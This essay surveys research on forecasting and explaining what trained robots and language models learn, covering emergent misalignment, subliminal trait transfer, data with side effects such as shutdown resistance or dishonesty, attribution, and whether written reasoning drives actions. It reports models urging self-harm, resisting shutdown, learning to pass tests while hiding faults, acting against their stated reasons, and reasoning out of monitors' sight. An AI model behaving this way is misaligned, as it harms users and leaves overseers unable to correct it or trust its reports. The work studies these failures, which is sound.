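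The objection is serious because the verbaliser starts its training as a summariser of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions sometimes quote the input word for word. They reply that a description cannot reproduce the whole input, because the texts are longer than the descriptions can be. But good reconstruction may not require the whole text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that a reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the input, and no description, explained 0.64 of the variance. A full autoencoder that read the activity at 12 successive points explained about 0.8, and its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 successive tokens of the input. Descriptions from the standard version, which reads one point, repeated only 2.8. So a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that a description contains more than recent input.

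Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer specific questions about another model's activity, have the same problem. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists invented answers and vagueness among the oracles' faults, and notes that text inversion makes them hard to evaluate. An oracle can also guess from the question itself. If an engineer asks whether the robot has learned to avoid guests, "yes" is a plausible answer even without any information about the robot.

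In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) separate the two explanations by keeping the text fixed and changing the weights. They took three fine-tuned copies of each of four base models. One copy had learned to hint at the word "moon" without saying it, another at "ship" and the third at "snow". All three copies received the same prompts, which asked for the secret word and contained none of the three words. The verbaliser had been trained only on the original model.

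The verbaliser's descriptions of each copy included that copy's own word at 12% to 25% of the points in the prompt, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Text inversion can't explain this difference, because the text was the same for all three copies and would have led to similar descriptions. At least some of what the verbaliser writes therefore comes from what fine-tuning did to the model.

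The test was favourable, though, because each lesson concerned a single common word that the copy had repeatedly practised hinting at. A household lesson may rest on one or two corrections. The descriptions also gave the word without the rule. At one point in a prompt, the description of the "moon" copy placed the word in an invented trivia quiz and did not mention that the model avoided it. From a similar description of the cup robot, an owner might learn that the lesson involved cups and evenings, but not whether the robot was now more or less likely to clear the cups.

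## Predicting from the data what will be learned

The reports in the last section all describe a model after training. An owner who wants to decide before training could look at the observations the robot is about to learn from, which are often easy to understand. But one observation can fit several hypotheses, as the correction near the laptop showed. Experiments with language models show that training can even change behaviour that has no visible connection with the data.

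### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure program code also changed its answers to questions unrelated to programming, which one would not expect from the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to get money and argued for wiping out humanity. This effect is known as emergent misalignment. Researchers have since produced it with bad medical advice, with rewards for cheating on harmless tasks and even with examples of unpopular taste in music or art, and training a single rank-1 adapter is enough to cause it.

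Suppose an owner praises a robot for pushing clutter under the bed before visitors arrive. The owner would probably describe the lesson as "tidy quickly when guests are coming". If the robot generalised the way these language models did, it might also become more likely to hide a broken glass.

Researchers disagree about why this happens. Some think fine-tuning strengthens a harmful character the model could already imitate, others attribute it to the intent the data implies, and others to the training process itself. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation and that one can predict where it will appear. They ran models on the fine-tuning data and on 822 test prompts before fine-tuning them, and measured how far the internal activity for each prompt was from the average activity for the data. After fine-tuning,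 the models gave the most harmful answers to the prompts closest to the data. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. Before fine-tuning, it was only −0.07.

That figure probably overstates a little how well the method predicts, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and showed the layer of each model that gave the best correlation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards, so the signal is likely real.

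The effect also depends on features of the data that a summary of its content would leave out. When Li and colleagues rewrote the same content in another format, for example by turning medical advice into small program functions, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in response length explained most of an apparent recovery in which a few good examples seemed to undo the damage almost at once. An owner reading the observations would have no reason to consider their length.

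### Traits carried by unrelated data

A careful reader can see that something is wrong with the data that causes emergent misalignment, but not with the data in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) describe the standard experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A language model, the teacher, is told to love owls and then writes sequences of numbers. A filter removes any output that refers to the trait. Another copy of the same model, the student, is fine-tuned on the numbers and then shows the same preference for owls.

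Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with other animals, using 10,000 number sequences for each. Before fine-tuning, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" After fine-tuning on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of its answers when training and testing both used the model's default instructions, and in up to 97.9% when both used instructions that called it ChatGPT.

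In Blank and colleagues' explanation, the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in roughly one direction. This shift makes the teacher favour the animal and slightly changes which numbers it picks. The student can imitate those numbers by learning the same shift, which also gives it the preference for the animal. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher's activity while it wrote the numbers, the student learned almost none of the preference. When they added the direction without any instruction, the student learned the preference.

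This also explains why the teacher and student usually have to share a base model. The same preference affects number choices differently in different models, so one model's numbers do little to pass it on to another. What the student learns therefore depends on its weights as well as the numbers, and even a perfect reader could not find the trait in the numbers without knowing something about those weights.

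Subliminal learning is fragile, though. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on the rank of the LoRA adapter and disappears when training changes all the weights. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually take tens of thousands of examples. A few corrections from a person are very unlikely to pass on a trait this way. A fleet of robots that learn from one another's records comes closer to the conditions for subliminal learning, because the robots may share a base model and can produce a lot of data.

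### Guessing a side effect by reading

Small datasets of ordinary-looking text can have surprising effects too. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built a program that searches for such datasets. It found 6,575, typically with about 150 questions and answers each, that made a small model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or recommending drunk driving. The model trained on one dataset of everyday questions and answers responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

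Ye and colleagues asked 21 machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and pick which of the eight behaviours each would cause. Many datasets cause several, so a random guess would have been right half the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier language model, was right 86% of the time. Much of the model's lead came from answering "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets in the study caused. If only the behaviour the search targeted counts as correct, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, with 12.5% expected by chance.

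These datasets are harder than average, because the search favoured ones whose effects other language models failed to predict. But datasets can also have unexpected effects when nobody has searched for them. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7, which turned out after release to have made the model less honest.

When the researchers fine-tuned five other models on the datasets, 72% of the datasets had the same side effect on all five. Most side effects therefore seem to depend more on the data than on the model, so it may be possible to predict them from the data.

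### Adding the data's average activity to the model

If the effect of data depends partly on the model, it makes sense to involve the model in the forecast. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, call this task Data2Behavior and propose a method that requires no training:

1. Run the untrained model on every training example and record its activity at the last token, in each layer.
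2. Average this activity over all the examples.
3. Ask the model test questions, such as which animal it likes best, and add a multiple of the average to its activity while it answers.
4. Count how often the behaviour in question appears.

For each layer, the calculation is

*h* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *h*ᵢ  and  *a*′ = *a* + *α* *h*

Here *h*ᵢ is the activity for the *i*-th of *n* examples, *a* is the model's activity on a test question, *a*′ is the altered activity, and *α* sets the strength of the addition. Averaging may preserve a slight lean towards pandas that is too weak to notice in any one example, while cancelling out unrelated details.

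Wang and colleagues tested this on four datasets that looked harmless but shifted a model's preferences. A keyword search and a language model reading the data found nothing in any of them. The results for Qwen3-14B were:

| Preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
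| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom are good. The forecast for Reagan has the right direction, but an owner who accepted the predicted rise to 22% would be dismayed by the actual 98.4%. The forecast for New York is wrong. Fine-tuning on a normal dataset, without the hidden lean, also cut the preference for New York to 0.8%, so fine-tuning this model seems to have suppressed that answer regardless of the data's slant. Adding an average to the model's activity can't reproduce this effect, because it leaves out the fine-tuning update.

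The choice of *α* is another weakness. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but an engineer making a real forecast would have to choose *α* before knowing the outcome. No choice would have made the Reagan forecast accurate. In a separate test with smaller samples of the data, the predicted rate peaked at around 20% when *α* was 2, then fell at 3 as the model's answers began to turn nonsensical.

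They also forecast how often the model would give unsafe answers after training. Before training, it did so 40.75% of the time. The method correctly predicted a rise for all four datasets tested, but got their order badly wrong. It predicted larger rises for two sets of ordinary instructions than for two sets of program code, but the code caused the larger rises, so an owner using the forecast to choose between the two kinds of data would have picked the one that made the model less safe.

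### Forecasting named failures

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of over 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each question asks for the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make one type of failure more common.

The right answers came from fine-tuning the models and then giving them 200 multiple-choice questions for each type of failure, with one bad option per question. A failure counted as emerging if the model picked the bad option significantly more often than before fine-tuning and the increase was larger than the drift that harmless training causes in the same model. The final test used the five most capable models and datasets that had not been used to build the forecaster. The failure emerged in 95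 of its 426 questions.

The main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the forecaster gave a higher forecast to a randomly chosen case in which the failure emerged than to a randomly chosen case in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The test contains 95 × 331 = 31,445 pairs of one case of each kind, so a score of 0.801 means ranking about 25,200 of them correctly.

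| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model about to be trained | 0.448 |
| Frontier models asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned to forecast | 0.682 |
| How common the failure is in general | 0.713 |
| Frontier models shown results from weaker models | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| Four signals combined by a formula | 0.801 |

The first row is disappointing for an owner, who would most naturally ask the robot how a lesson would change it. The models' forecasts of their own changes were no help. Chen and colleagues caution that these models were weaker than the other forecasters, so they may be poor at forecasting in general rather than lack self-knowledge.

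The best forecaster uses four signals, all available before training:

- **Base rate:** how often this failure emerged in earlier training runs.
- **Coherence:** how consistently the dataset pushes towards this failure. One language model examines 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a short report, and another uses the report to give a score.
- **Spread:** the highest coherence score that the dataset receives for any of the 16 failures.
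- **Susceptibility:** how often the model already picks the bad option.

A logistic unit, like the one in the cup robot, combines them:

*z* = −1.97 + 0.96 × base rate − 0.50 × coherence + 2.40 × spread − 0.19 × susceptibility

Each signal is measured in standard deviations from its average, and the sigmoid turns *z* into a probability. If all four signals are average, the forecast is 12%. If coherence and spread are both one standard deviation above average, it rises to 48%. The negative weight on coherence looks odd, but coherence and spread are almost perfectly correlated (0.97), and dropping coherence from the formula does not make the forecasts worse.

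The large weight on spread fits what researchers know about emergent misalignment. A dataset that strongly trains a model towards one kind of bad behaviour tends to cause others as well, so we can predict a lot about the rest from its worst feature.

The forecaster in the fourth row of the table uses only how common each failure is, not the content of the data, yet it scores 0.713, better than every frontier model asked directly. But because it gives every dataset the same forecast for a given failure, it does no better than chance at predicting which dataset will cause, say, deception. The forecasters that use the content of the data still score about 0.80 on that task.

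AUROC also doesn't measure whether the probabilities are right, because it depends only on their order. The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, does measure this, and lower is better. The formula scored 0.134. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals, ranked the cases nearly as well as the formula but had a Brier score of 0.206, which is worse than the roughly 0.173 it would have scored by answering "22%" to every question. An owner would therefore get a better probability from the formula than from a language model given the same evidence.

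These forecasts fall far short of explaining what a model will learn. They cover only failures on a list, and a household robot's mistakes may be too particular for any list. Only one of the four signals depends on the model, and it has the smallest weight, so the forecast mostly describes how risky the data is in general. The outcomes come from answers to multiple-choice questions, which may not match what a model does when it acts freely. When Chen and colleagues used their signals to remove risky examples from a real dataset, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but a test with open-ended conversations showed no clear benefit.

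### Directions for character traits

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, could provide something closer to a sentence, because each vector has a name. As Li and colleagues describe the method, a model answers questions once with an instruction to be evil and once with an instruction to be kind, and the difference in its average activity is the vector for "evil". To screen a dataset, an engineer can run the model on the examples and measure how far its activity lies along a given vector. If the data scores high on the vector for flattery, for example, the engineer can tell the owner before training that the data leans towards flattery.

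Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tested a close relative of this method. They trained a simple classifier to separate a model's activity on answers that strongly showed a behaviour from its activity on answers that showed the opposite. The classifier's direction then gave every training example a score:

score = *w* · (*h* − *μ*)

Here *h* is the average activity on the example, *μ* is the average over all the examples, and *w* is the direction, scaled to length 1. As a check, they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples with the highest scores took out 76.4% of the financial advice and cut the rate to 2.7%. Removing 6,000 at random cut it only to 13.9%.

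However, a language model that read the examples did even better. It identified 97.3% of the bad advice, and the misaligned answers disappeared. Reading works well when the fault is visible in the text, so a direction in the model's activity would be more valuable for data like the number sequences, where reading does not reveal the fault.

It is unclear how long one set of vectors would remain useful for a robot that keeps learning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors from an early stage of a model's training still steer the finished model, which suggests they are fairly durable. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure fails to find a vector for some traits, although using one from a related, fine-tuned model can work. The paper does not establish whether a set of vectors still works after further fine-tuning.

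A single vector also doesn't seem to cover every kind of misalignment. Li and colleagues compared directions extracted from models after harmful fine-tuning. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned. These directions were not persona vectors made from instructions, but the result suggests that screening a lesson for a single "bad" direction is not enough to tell the owner that it is safe.

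### Which observation caused the change

An owner might also ask the reverse question of which observation made the robot start leaving cups out in the evening. Training-data attribution is the field that studies this. Its basic idea is to remove one example, train again and see whether the behaviour changes. The cup robot has had two lessons, so this takes two retrainings, which show that the objection caused the change.

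A model trained on a million examples would need a million retrainings. Influence functions estimate the result without any. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula:

influence of *z* on *q* = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

Here *z* is a training example and *q* is the behaviour to be explained. L is the loss, which is low when the model is likely to produce the given output. The gradient ∇L lists how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. Without the middle term, the formula multiplies two gradients, and the result is large and positive if learning from *z* moves the weights in a direction that also makes *q* more likely. The middle term uses the Hessian, H, a table of how each entry of the gradient changes with each weight. This term corrects for the same step mattering more for some combinations of weights than for others.

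The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so for a network with a million weights it has a trillion entries, and practical methods approximate it. Rosser and Lee report that one of the best known, EK-FAC, took about two hours on eight H200 chips to score 25,000 training examples. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change in the weights would lower the loss, but training a large network usually stops well before that.

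Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions identify the training sentences that teach a model a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They trained small language models with and without those sentences, and studied the cases that a model got right only if it had seen them. For the pattern in "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential examples contained the pattern. For the pattern in "the boy hurt himself", the best method reached only 30%, while a plain search for matching words reached 100%. For facts, no method got above 35%. Many of the examples that didn't contain the pattern or fact were still relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee".

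Attribution is harder when many documents teach the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. With one document per fact, the TRAK method found the right document about 90% of the time. With fifty documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. When the model had to learn rules for sorting objects, which are closer to a household lesson, no method based on gradients found more than 32%.

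Yu and colleagues traced part of the failure to the loss. If the model gives the correct word a probability of *p*, the usual gradient contains the factor 1 − *p*, so it almost vanishes once the model is confident, even when the model learned the fact from that word. The cup robot's formula has the same factor, target − prediction, so it would give almost no weight to a lesson the robot has learned well. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document, which raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. Current reliability may therefore reflect the standard formula more than the limits of what is possible.

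In their main experiment, Rosser and Lee looked for the training examples behind several habits of a chat model, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. They then removed the 10% of examples with the highest scores and trained the model again. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording of that kind, so removing 10% should have been more than enough, but the model used the phrase as often as before. For nearly all the habits, removing the highest-scoring examples worked no better than removing random ones, whichever attribution method they used. The one clear exception was refusing harmful requests.

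Training only on programming problems also brought out many of the habits. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had acquired them earlier, as part of a general assistant character, and that almost any examples of an assistant at work would bring them out. If the robot's habit had a similar origin, its explanation "I do this because of what you said on Tuesday" would be false, even though the habit first appeared after Tuesday's lesson.

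Attribution can also be abused. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. After an accident, for example, a manufacturer would have an incentive to choose a method that traces the fault to the owner's corrections.

A household system may not need an approximation. If a lesson rests on twenty corrections, an engineer could retrain twenty copies, leaving out a different correction each time. The effect of two similar corrections could still be missed, because removing either one alone would change nothing. Random variation between training runs could also be mistaken for the effect of a correction, so the engineer would need to train each copy several times.

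### Training a copy and testing it

An engineer can also forecast what the robot will learn by training a copy of its network on the new observations and testing the copy in simulation. The robot in the house keeps its old weights while the engineer tells the owner what changed in the copy. Because the copy contains the real update, the engineer doesn't need a theory of generalisation to make the forecast.

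Forecasting saves little time for lessons of this size. Wang and colleagues' forecast of the panda preference took about seven and a half minutes on one chip, and fine-tuning the model took 42 minutes. Most owners could wait the extra half hour, given that the forecast for New York was wrong by 80 percentage points. Forecasting makes more sense for a company that trains large models on many candidate datasets. It can also help owners choose what to test. For example, they could use Li and colleagues' measure of distance to find and test situations that the network represents much like the lesson.

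A trial also needs a comparison. The preference for New York dropped after training on the New York dataset, but it dropped after training on the normal dataset too, so the drop can't be attributed to what was specific to the New York dataset. Domingues and colleagues therefore train a second copy of the model on the same prompts with harmless answers, and attribute to the lesson only what the first copy does and the second does not.

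Even a careful trial reveals only the changes that someone tests for. Many studies of emergent misalignment use fewer than ten questions and report one overall rate. Domingues and colleagues instead tested eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 items, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could differ widely in what they did wrong. A copy that passes a general safety test may therefore still have become much worse in one respect.

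The change may also appear only in certain circumstances. Nief and colleagues' student model, which had learned to favor wolves, mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when its instructions began with the same standard sentence as during training, and in 12.9% without that sentence. The sentence gives the model's name and maker, and has nothing to do with animals. For a robot, the equivalent could be anything that was present during every lesson, such as the kitchen radio. A simulation without the radio might show almost no change in the robot's behavior.

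The copy the engineer tests must also be the one that goes into the robot. Ye and colleagues found that some of their datasets lost their side effect when they trained on them a second time, so a dataset with no side effect the first time can presumably produce one the second time. If the engineer tests one copy and then repeats the training on the robot itself, the robot will have different weights from the ones the owner approved.

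Chen and colleagues also worry about retraining a copy each time it fails and then testing it again. After enough rounds, the copy may have learned to pass the tests without losing the fault, or even to hide it. Keeping some tests aside for a final check would help, as long as nobody uses the results for more training.

A successful trial gives the owner a list of situations in which the new robot acts differently from the old one. Even an accurate list can leave out the hypothesis that connects these situations. If the new robot leaves cups alone on all twelve tested evenings, the reason could be the hour, the lamp or the owner's absence, and the owner can't predict what it will do on the thirteenth without knowing which.

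## Whether a robot's stated reasons drive its actions

Suppose the robot that left cups alone on all twelve tested evenings tells its owner, "I leave cups alone after eight o'clock." This would let the owner predict what the robot will do on the thirteenth evening, but only if the hour affects whether it leaves cups alone. If the robot would also leave the same cup alone at noon, the stated reason is false, even if it sounds sensible.

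A stated reason can be tested by changing what it mentions, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the action changes. How likely a robot is to pass this test depends on where the reason comes from. A program can extract the reason from the plan the robot carried out, or a second network can write one after the robot has acted. Some newer robots write their reasons before they move and use the text to choose their movements.

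### Reading the reason off the plan

In *Integrated Commonsense Reasoning and Deep Learning for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics*, Mota, Sridharan and Leonardis describe a two-armed Baxter robot that arranges blocks, toys and fruit on a table. Software turns its camera images into statements such as "the blue block is on the orange block". A logic program combines these statements with rules about what each action does and when it is impossible, then plans a sequence of actions to reach the goal.

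When someone asks why the robot picked up the blue block, another program works back through the plan:

1. List the actions that came later, such as picking up the orange block.
2. Find the rules that could have made those actions impossible.
3. Look for a condition in those rules that held before the robot picked up the blue block but not afterwards.
4. Put this condition and the later action into a sentence template.

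Here the rule is that the robot can't pick up a block while another block is on top of it, so the robot answers that it had to pick up the orange block, which was below the blue one. For a "why not" question, the program looks for a rule that ruled out the alternative. For example, the robot says it didn't put the blue cube on the tennis ball "because the tennis ball has an irregular surface".

Mota and colleagues tested this with 800 questions about 200 plans for real scenes and compared the facts in each answer with those in an expected answer. For "why" questions, 94.75% of the facts the robot gave were expected, and it gave 94.75% of the expected facts. For "why not" questions, the figures were 95.16% and 98.88%.

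If the fact mentioned in an answer of this kind were different, the plan should usually be different too. If the blue block had not been on the orange one, the planner would not have needed to move it. But the robot misjudged spatial relations about 15% of the time, so it might move the blue block because it wrongly judged it to be on top of the orange one. Its answer would then be wrong about the table, even though it correctly gave the reason for the plan.

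The method explains why one step was needed for another, but it doesn't explain why the robot chose this plan over an equally good one. If no rule excluded the alternative, the program has no fact to cite as a reason. The plan also doesn't cover how the arm moved, because separate software worked out the grasp and the path.

### A robot that worked by touch

The plan leaves out even more of the reasons for a robot's actions when a neural network helps choose the steps. In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) built a robot that opens medicine bottles, including some with safety caps that must be pushed or pinched before they turn. It learned from 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove that recorded their hand positions and the forces on their hands.

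A program derived a grammar from the order of actions in the demonstrations. The grammar gives the probability of each action given the actions so far. A neural network separately predicted the next action from the position of the robot's gripper and the forces on it, and the robot combined the two predictions. In a simplified example with made-up numbers, the grammar might give "twist" a probability of 0.6 and "push" 0.4, while the neural network gives "twist" 0.2 and "push" 0.7. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.12 for "twist" and 0.28 for "push", so the robot pushes. An explanation based only on the grammar would be wrong here, because the grammar favoured twisting.

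The robot tried to open each of five bottles 31 times. It succeeded significantly more often when it used the grammar and the touch network together than when it used either alone.

Edmonds and colleagues then showed 150 students videos of the robot opening a bottle and failing to open it. One group saw only the videos, and each of the other four also got an explanation. The students rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they believed the robot could open a medicine bottle. They then watched a new video without an explanation and repeatedly predicted which of eight actions would come next.

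| Explanation | Trust, compared with videos only | Predictions, compared with videos only |
|---|---|---|
| Live display of the planner's steps | higher (*p* = 0.027) | better (*p* = 0.004) |
| Live display of forces on the gripper | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Both displays | higher (*p* = 0.019) | better (*p* = 0.002) |
| Written summary at the end | no significant difference | better (*p* = 0.036) |

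The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanation had no effect. Five groups make ten possible pairs, so some differences could appear by chance. A strict correction would require *p* below 0.005, and only the two strongest prediction results would meet that threshold. The evidence that the displays helped people predict the robot is therefore stronger than the evidence that they raised trust.

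More trust would not necessarily be good. Every group saw the same videos, so a higher rating did not reflect a more capable robot. The display of forces did not increase trust, although the touch network did better than the grammar on the bottle with the pinch lock. A clear list of steps could reassure an owner even if it left out much of what made the robot succeed.

### Explaining after the fact

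The researchers in that study wrote the summaries themselves from the robot's action plan, so the study doesn't show how well a machine would write them. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Jinkyu Kim and colleagues used one network to control a car's speed and direction and a second to write a sentence about what the car was doing and why. The second network learned from explanations that people had written for videos of human drivers.

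Kim and colleagues trained the explaining network to attend to the parts of the image that the driving network attended to. This links each explanation to a place in the image but not to the reason for the action. Suppose the driving network brakes because of a dark shadow on a crossing where a pedestrian is standing. Both networks attend to the same patch, and the explanation will probably mention the pedestrian, because that is what people mention. An engineer could expose the mistake by removing the pedestrian from the image and leaving the shadow.

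An explanation written afterwards also comes too late for an owner who wants to stop the action.

### Writing the reason before moving

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and output movements. Some of these models write out their reasoning first. General-purpose reasoning models can also control robots. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes Google's model learning to make a four-legged Spot robot step on the pedal of a bin and throw away soda cans.

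DeepThinkVLA, a model with 2.9 billion weights, controls a simulated robot arm. It receives an image and an instruction and writes a short text naming the objects and the next motion, such as "Turn the knob on the stove." It then uses the image, the instruction and this text to produce ten actions of seven numbers each. After the arm carries them out, the model receives a new image and writes a new text.

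The text comes before the movement, but that doesn't make it the cause. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write the process as

P(*z*, *a* | *o*) = P(*z* | *o*) × P(*a* | *z*, *o*)

Here *o* is what the robot observes, *z* is the text and *a* is the action. The last factor includes both *o* and *z*, so the image can affect the action directly, and the text could have no effect on it. The strictest definition of faithfulness requires the image to affect the action only through the text.

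In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) measured how much DeepThinkVLA's actions depend on its text. They replaced object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 attempts in each condition, using ten tasks in the same simulated scene. An attempt counted as a success if the robot completed the original task.

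| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| original | the model's own | 97.3% |
| original | names replaced | 76.5% |
| names replaced | the model's own, based on the altered instruction | 11.5% |
| names replaced | taken from the model when given the original instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that the reasoning text affects the robot's actions. The robot received the same wrong instruction in both, but the right reasoning raised its success by 47.8 percentage points. Success rose on every task, by 10.0 to 86.7 points. The image couldn't have caused this gain, because the scene was compatible with all ten tasks and only the reasoning identified the right one.

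The reasoning text is not the only influence, though. Trinh and colleagues predicted that the right reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate, but success was still 38.0 points below it. The wrong instruction may still have affected the actions directly, or its conflict with the reasoning may have disrupted them. A slight difference in how the researchers inserted the reasoning could also have contributed.

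The 76.5% in the second row is weak evidence that the robot usually ignores its own reasoning, because most of the replacement names referred to objects that weren't in the scene, so the robot often couldn't have done what the text described. Trinh and colleagues watched five of these attempts at one task. Three succeeded, and in the other two the robot went for the wrongly named object.

Altering the reasoning had much less effect when the scene made the task clearer. In an earlier run, altering it lowered success by 19.3 points on these ten tasks but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on three other sets of tasks. Many household tasks resemble those in the other three sets. If a robot writes "I will clear this cup because it is empty", its camera also shows that the cup is empty, so the action may depend on the image alone.

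Editing the robot's stated reason shows whether the text affects its actions, while swapping the empty cup for a full one shows whether emptiness does. A robot could pass one test and fail the other. For example, it might always act on its text but write "the cup is empty" whenever its owner is in the room. The owner mainly needs the cup test because it checks the reason itself.

Steering by text is still useful because it lets the owner step in. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment in which Zawalski and colleagues used a person's feedback to rewrite a robot's reasoning. Success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%. But models differ in how closely they follow their text. In another experiment that Trinh and colleagues describe, researchers paired the reasoning for one task with the instruction for another. The model GraspVLA carried out the task in the reasoning 94.2% of the time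 and never the one in the instruction.

Researchers can also cut the reasoning short. *Fast ECoT* (2025) stopped a robot model partway through its usual reasoning and measured how far the resulting action was from the one it chose after reasoning in full. A large difference means the action depended on the missing steps. The difference was notably small when the model wrote no reasoning at all, so its full reasoning had changed the action relatively little. *Fast ECoT* suggests this is because the model was built from an older one that had learned to act without reasoning.

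### When the words and the movement disagree

An owner could also compare what a robot writes with what it does. *Do What You Say* (2025) uses the term "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" for a mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions.

Foutter and colleagues looked for such mismatches in models that plan a car's path. Each model described the scene, gave a justification, named a manoeuvre such as "yield" and then produced a path. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked five links:

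- the scene and its description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the manoeuvre
- the manoeuvre and the path
- the justification and the path

A model trained to imitate example drives was tested on about 20,000 German driving scenes, and only 27.7% of its outputs passed all five checks. Further training that rewarded only accurate paths raised this to 43.4%. Adding a reward for consistency raised it to 61.4%, though the path error was about 4% larger than with the accuracy reward alone. The consistency reward came from a smaller model trained on Gemini's judgements, and Gemini also judged the results, so some of the gain may come from fitting Gemini's judgements rather than from greater consistency.

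They also used an image generator to add hazards, including fires, oncoming vehicles in the wrong lane and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. For the model trained for consistency, the reported percentages correspond to its reasoning responding to the hazard in 12 scenes and its path responding in 21. The model both recognised the hazard and responded for that reason in only five scenes. The paper describes this as 1.6 times the rate of Alpamayo, a leading driving model, but the difference is about two scenes.

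In one scene with a cyclist, a model trained only for accurate paths produced text calling for it to slow down, but then sped up. Alpamayo planned to yield but steered without braking. An owner who read only the text would have approved both plans.

The figures also suggest that the path sometimes responds to a hazard that the reasoning doesn't mention. This is safer than mentioning a hazard and not responding to it, but the owner still wouldn't know what the car was reacting to. The generated images were unlike anything the models had seen in training, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary driving.

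Even perfect consistency between a model's words and its movements would not prove that the words caused the movements. As Foutter and colleagues point out, a model could choose its path directly from the image and separately write text that matches the path. Checking consistency can rule out many false accounts, but to find the cause, an engineer still has to change something and see what happens.

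### What written reasoning leaves out

Researchers have studied written reasoning for longer in language models than in robots, and some recent findings are discouraging. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

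In one of the tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing down any working. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. Choosing whether to clear a cup is much easier, so a robot running on such a model could make the choice without writing anything. The reasons it writes might still be accurate, but it wouldn't need to write them in order to act.

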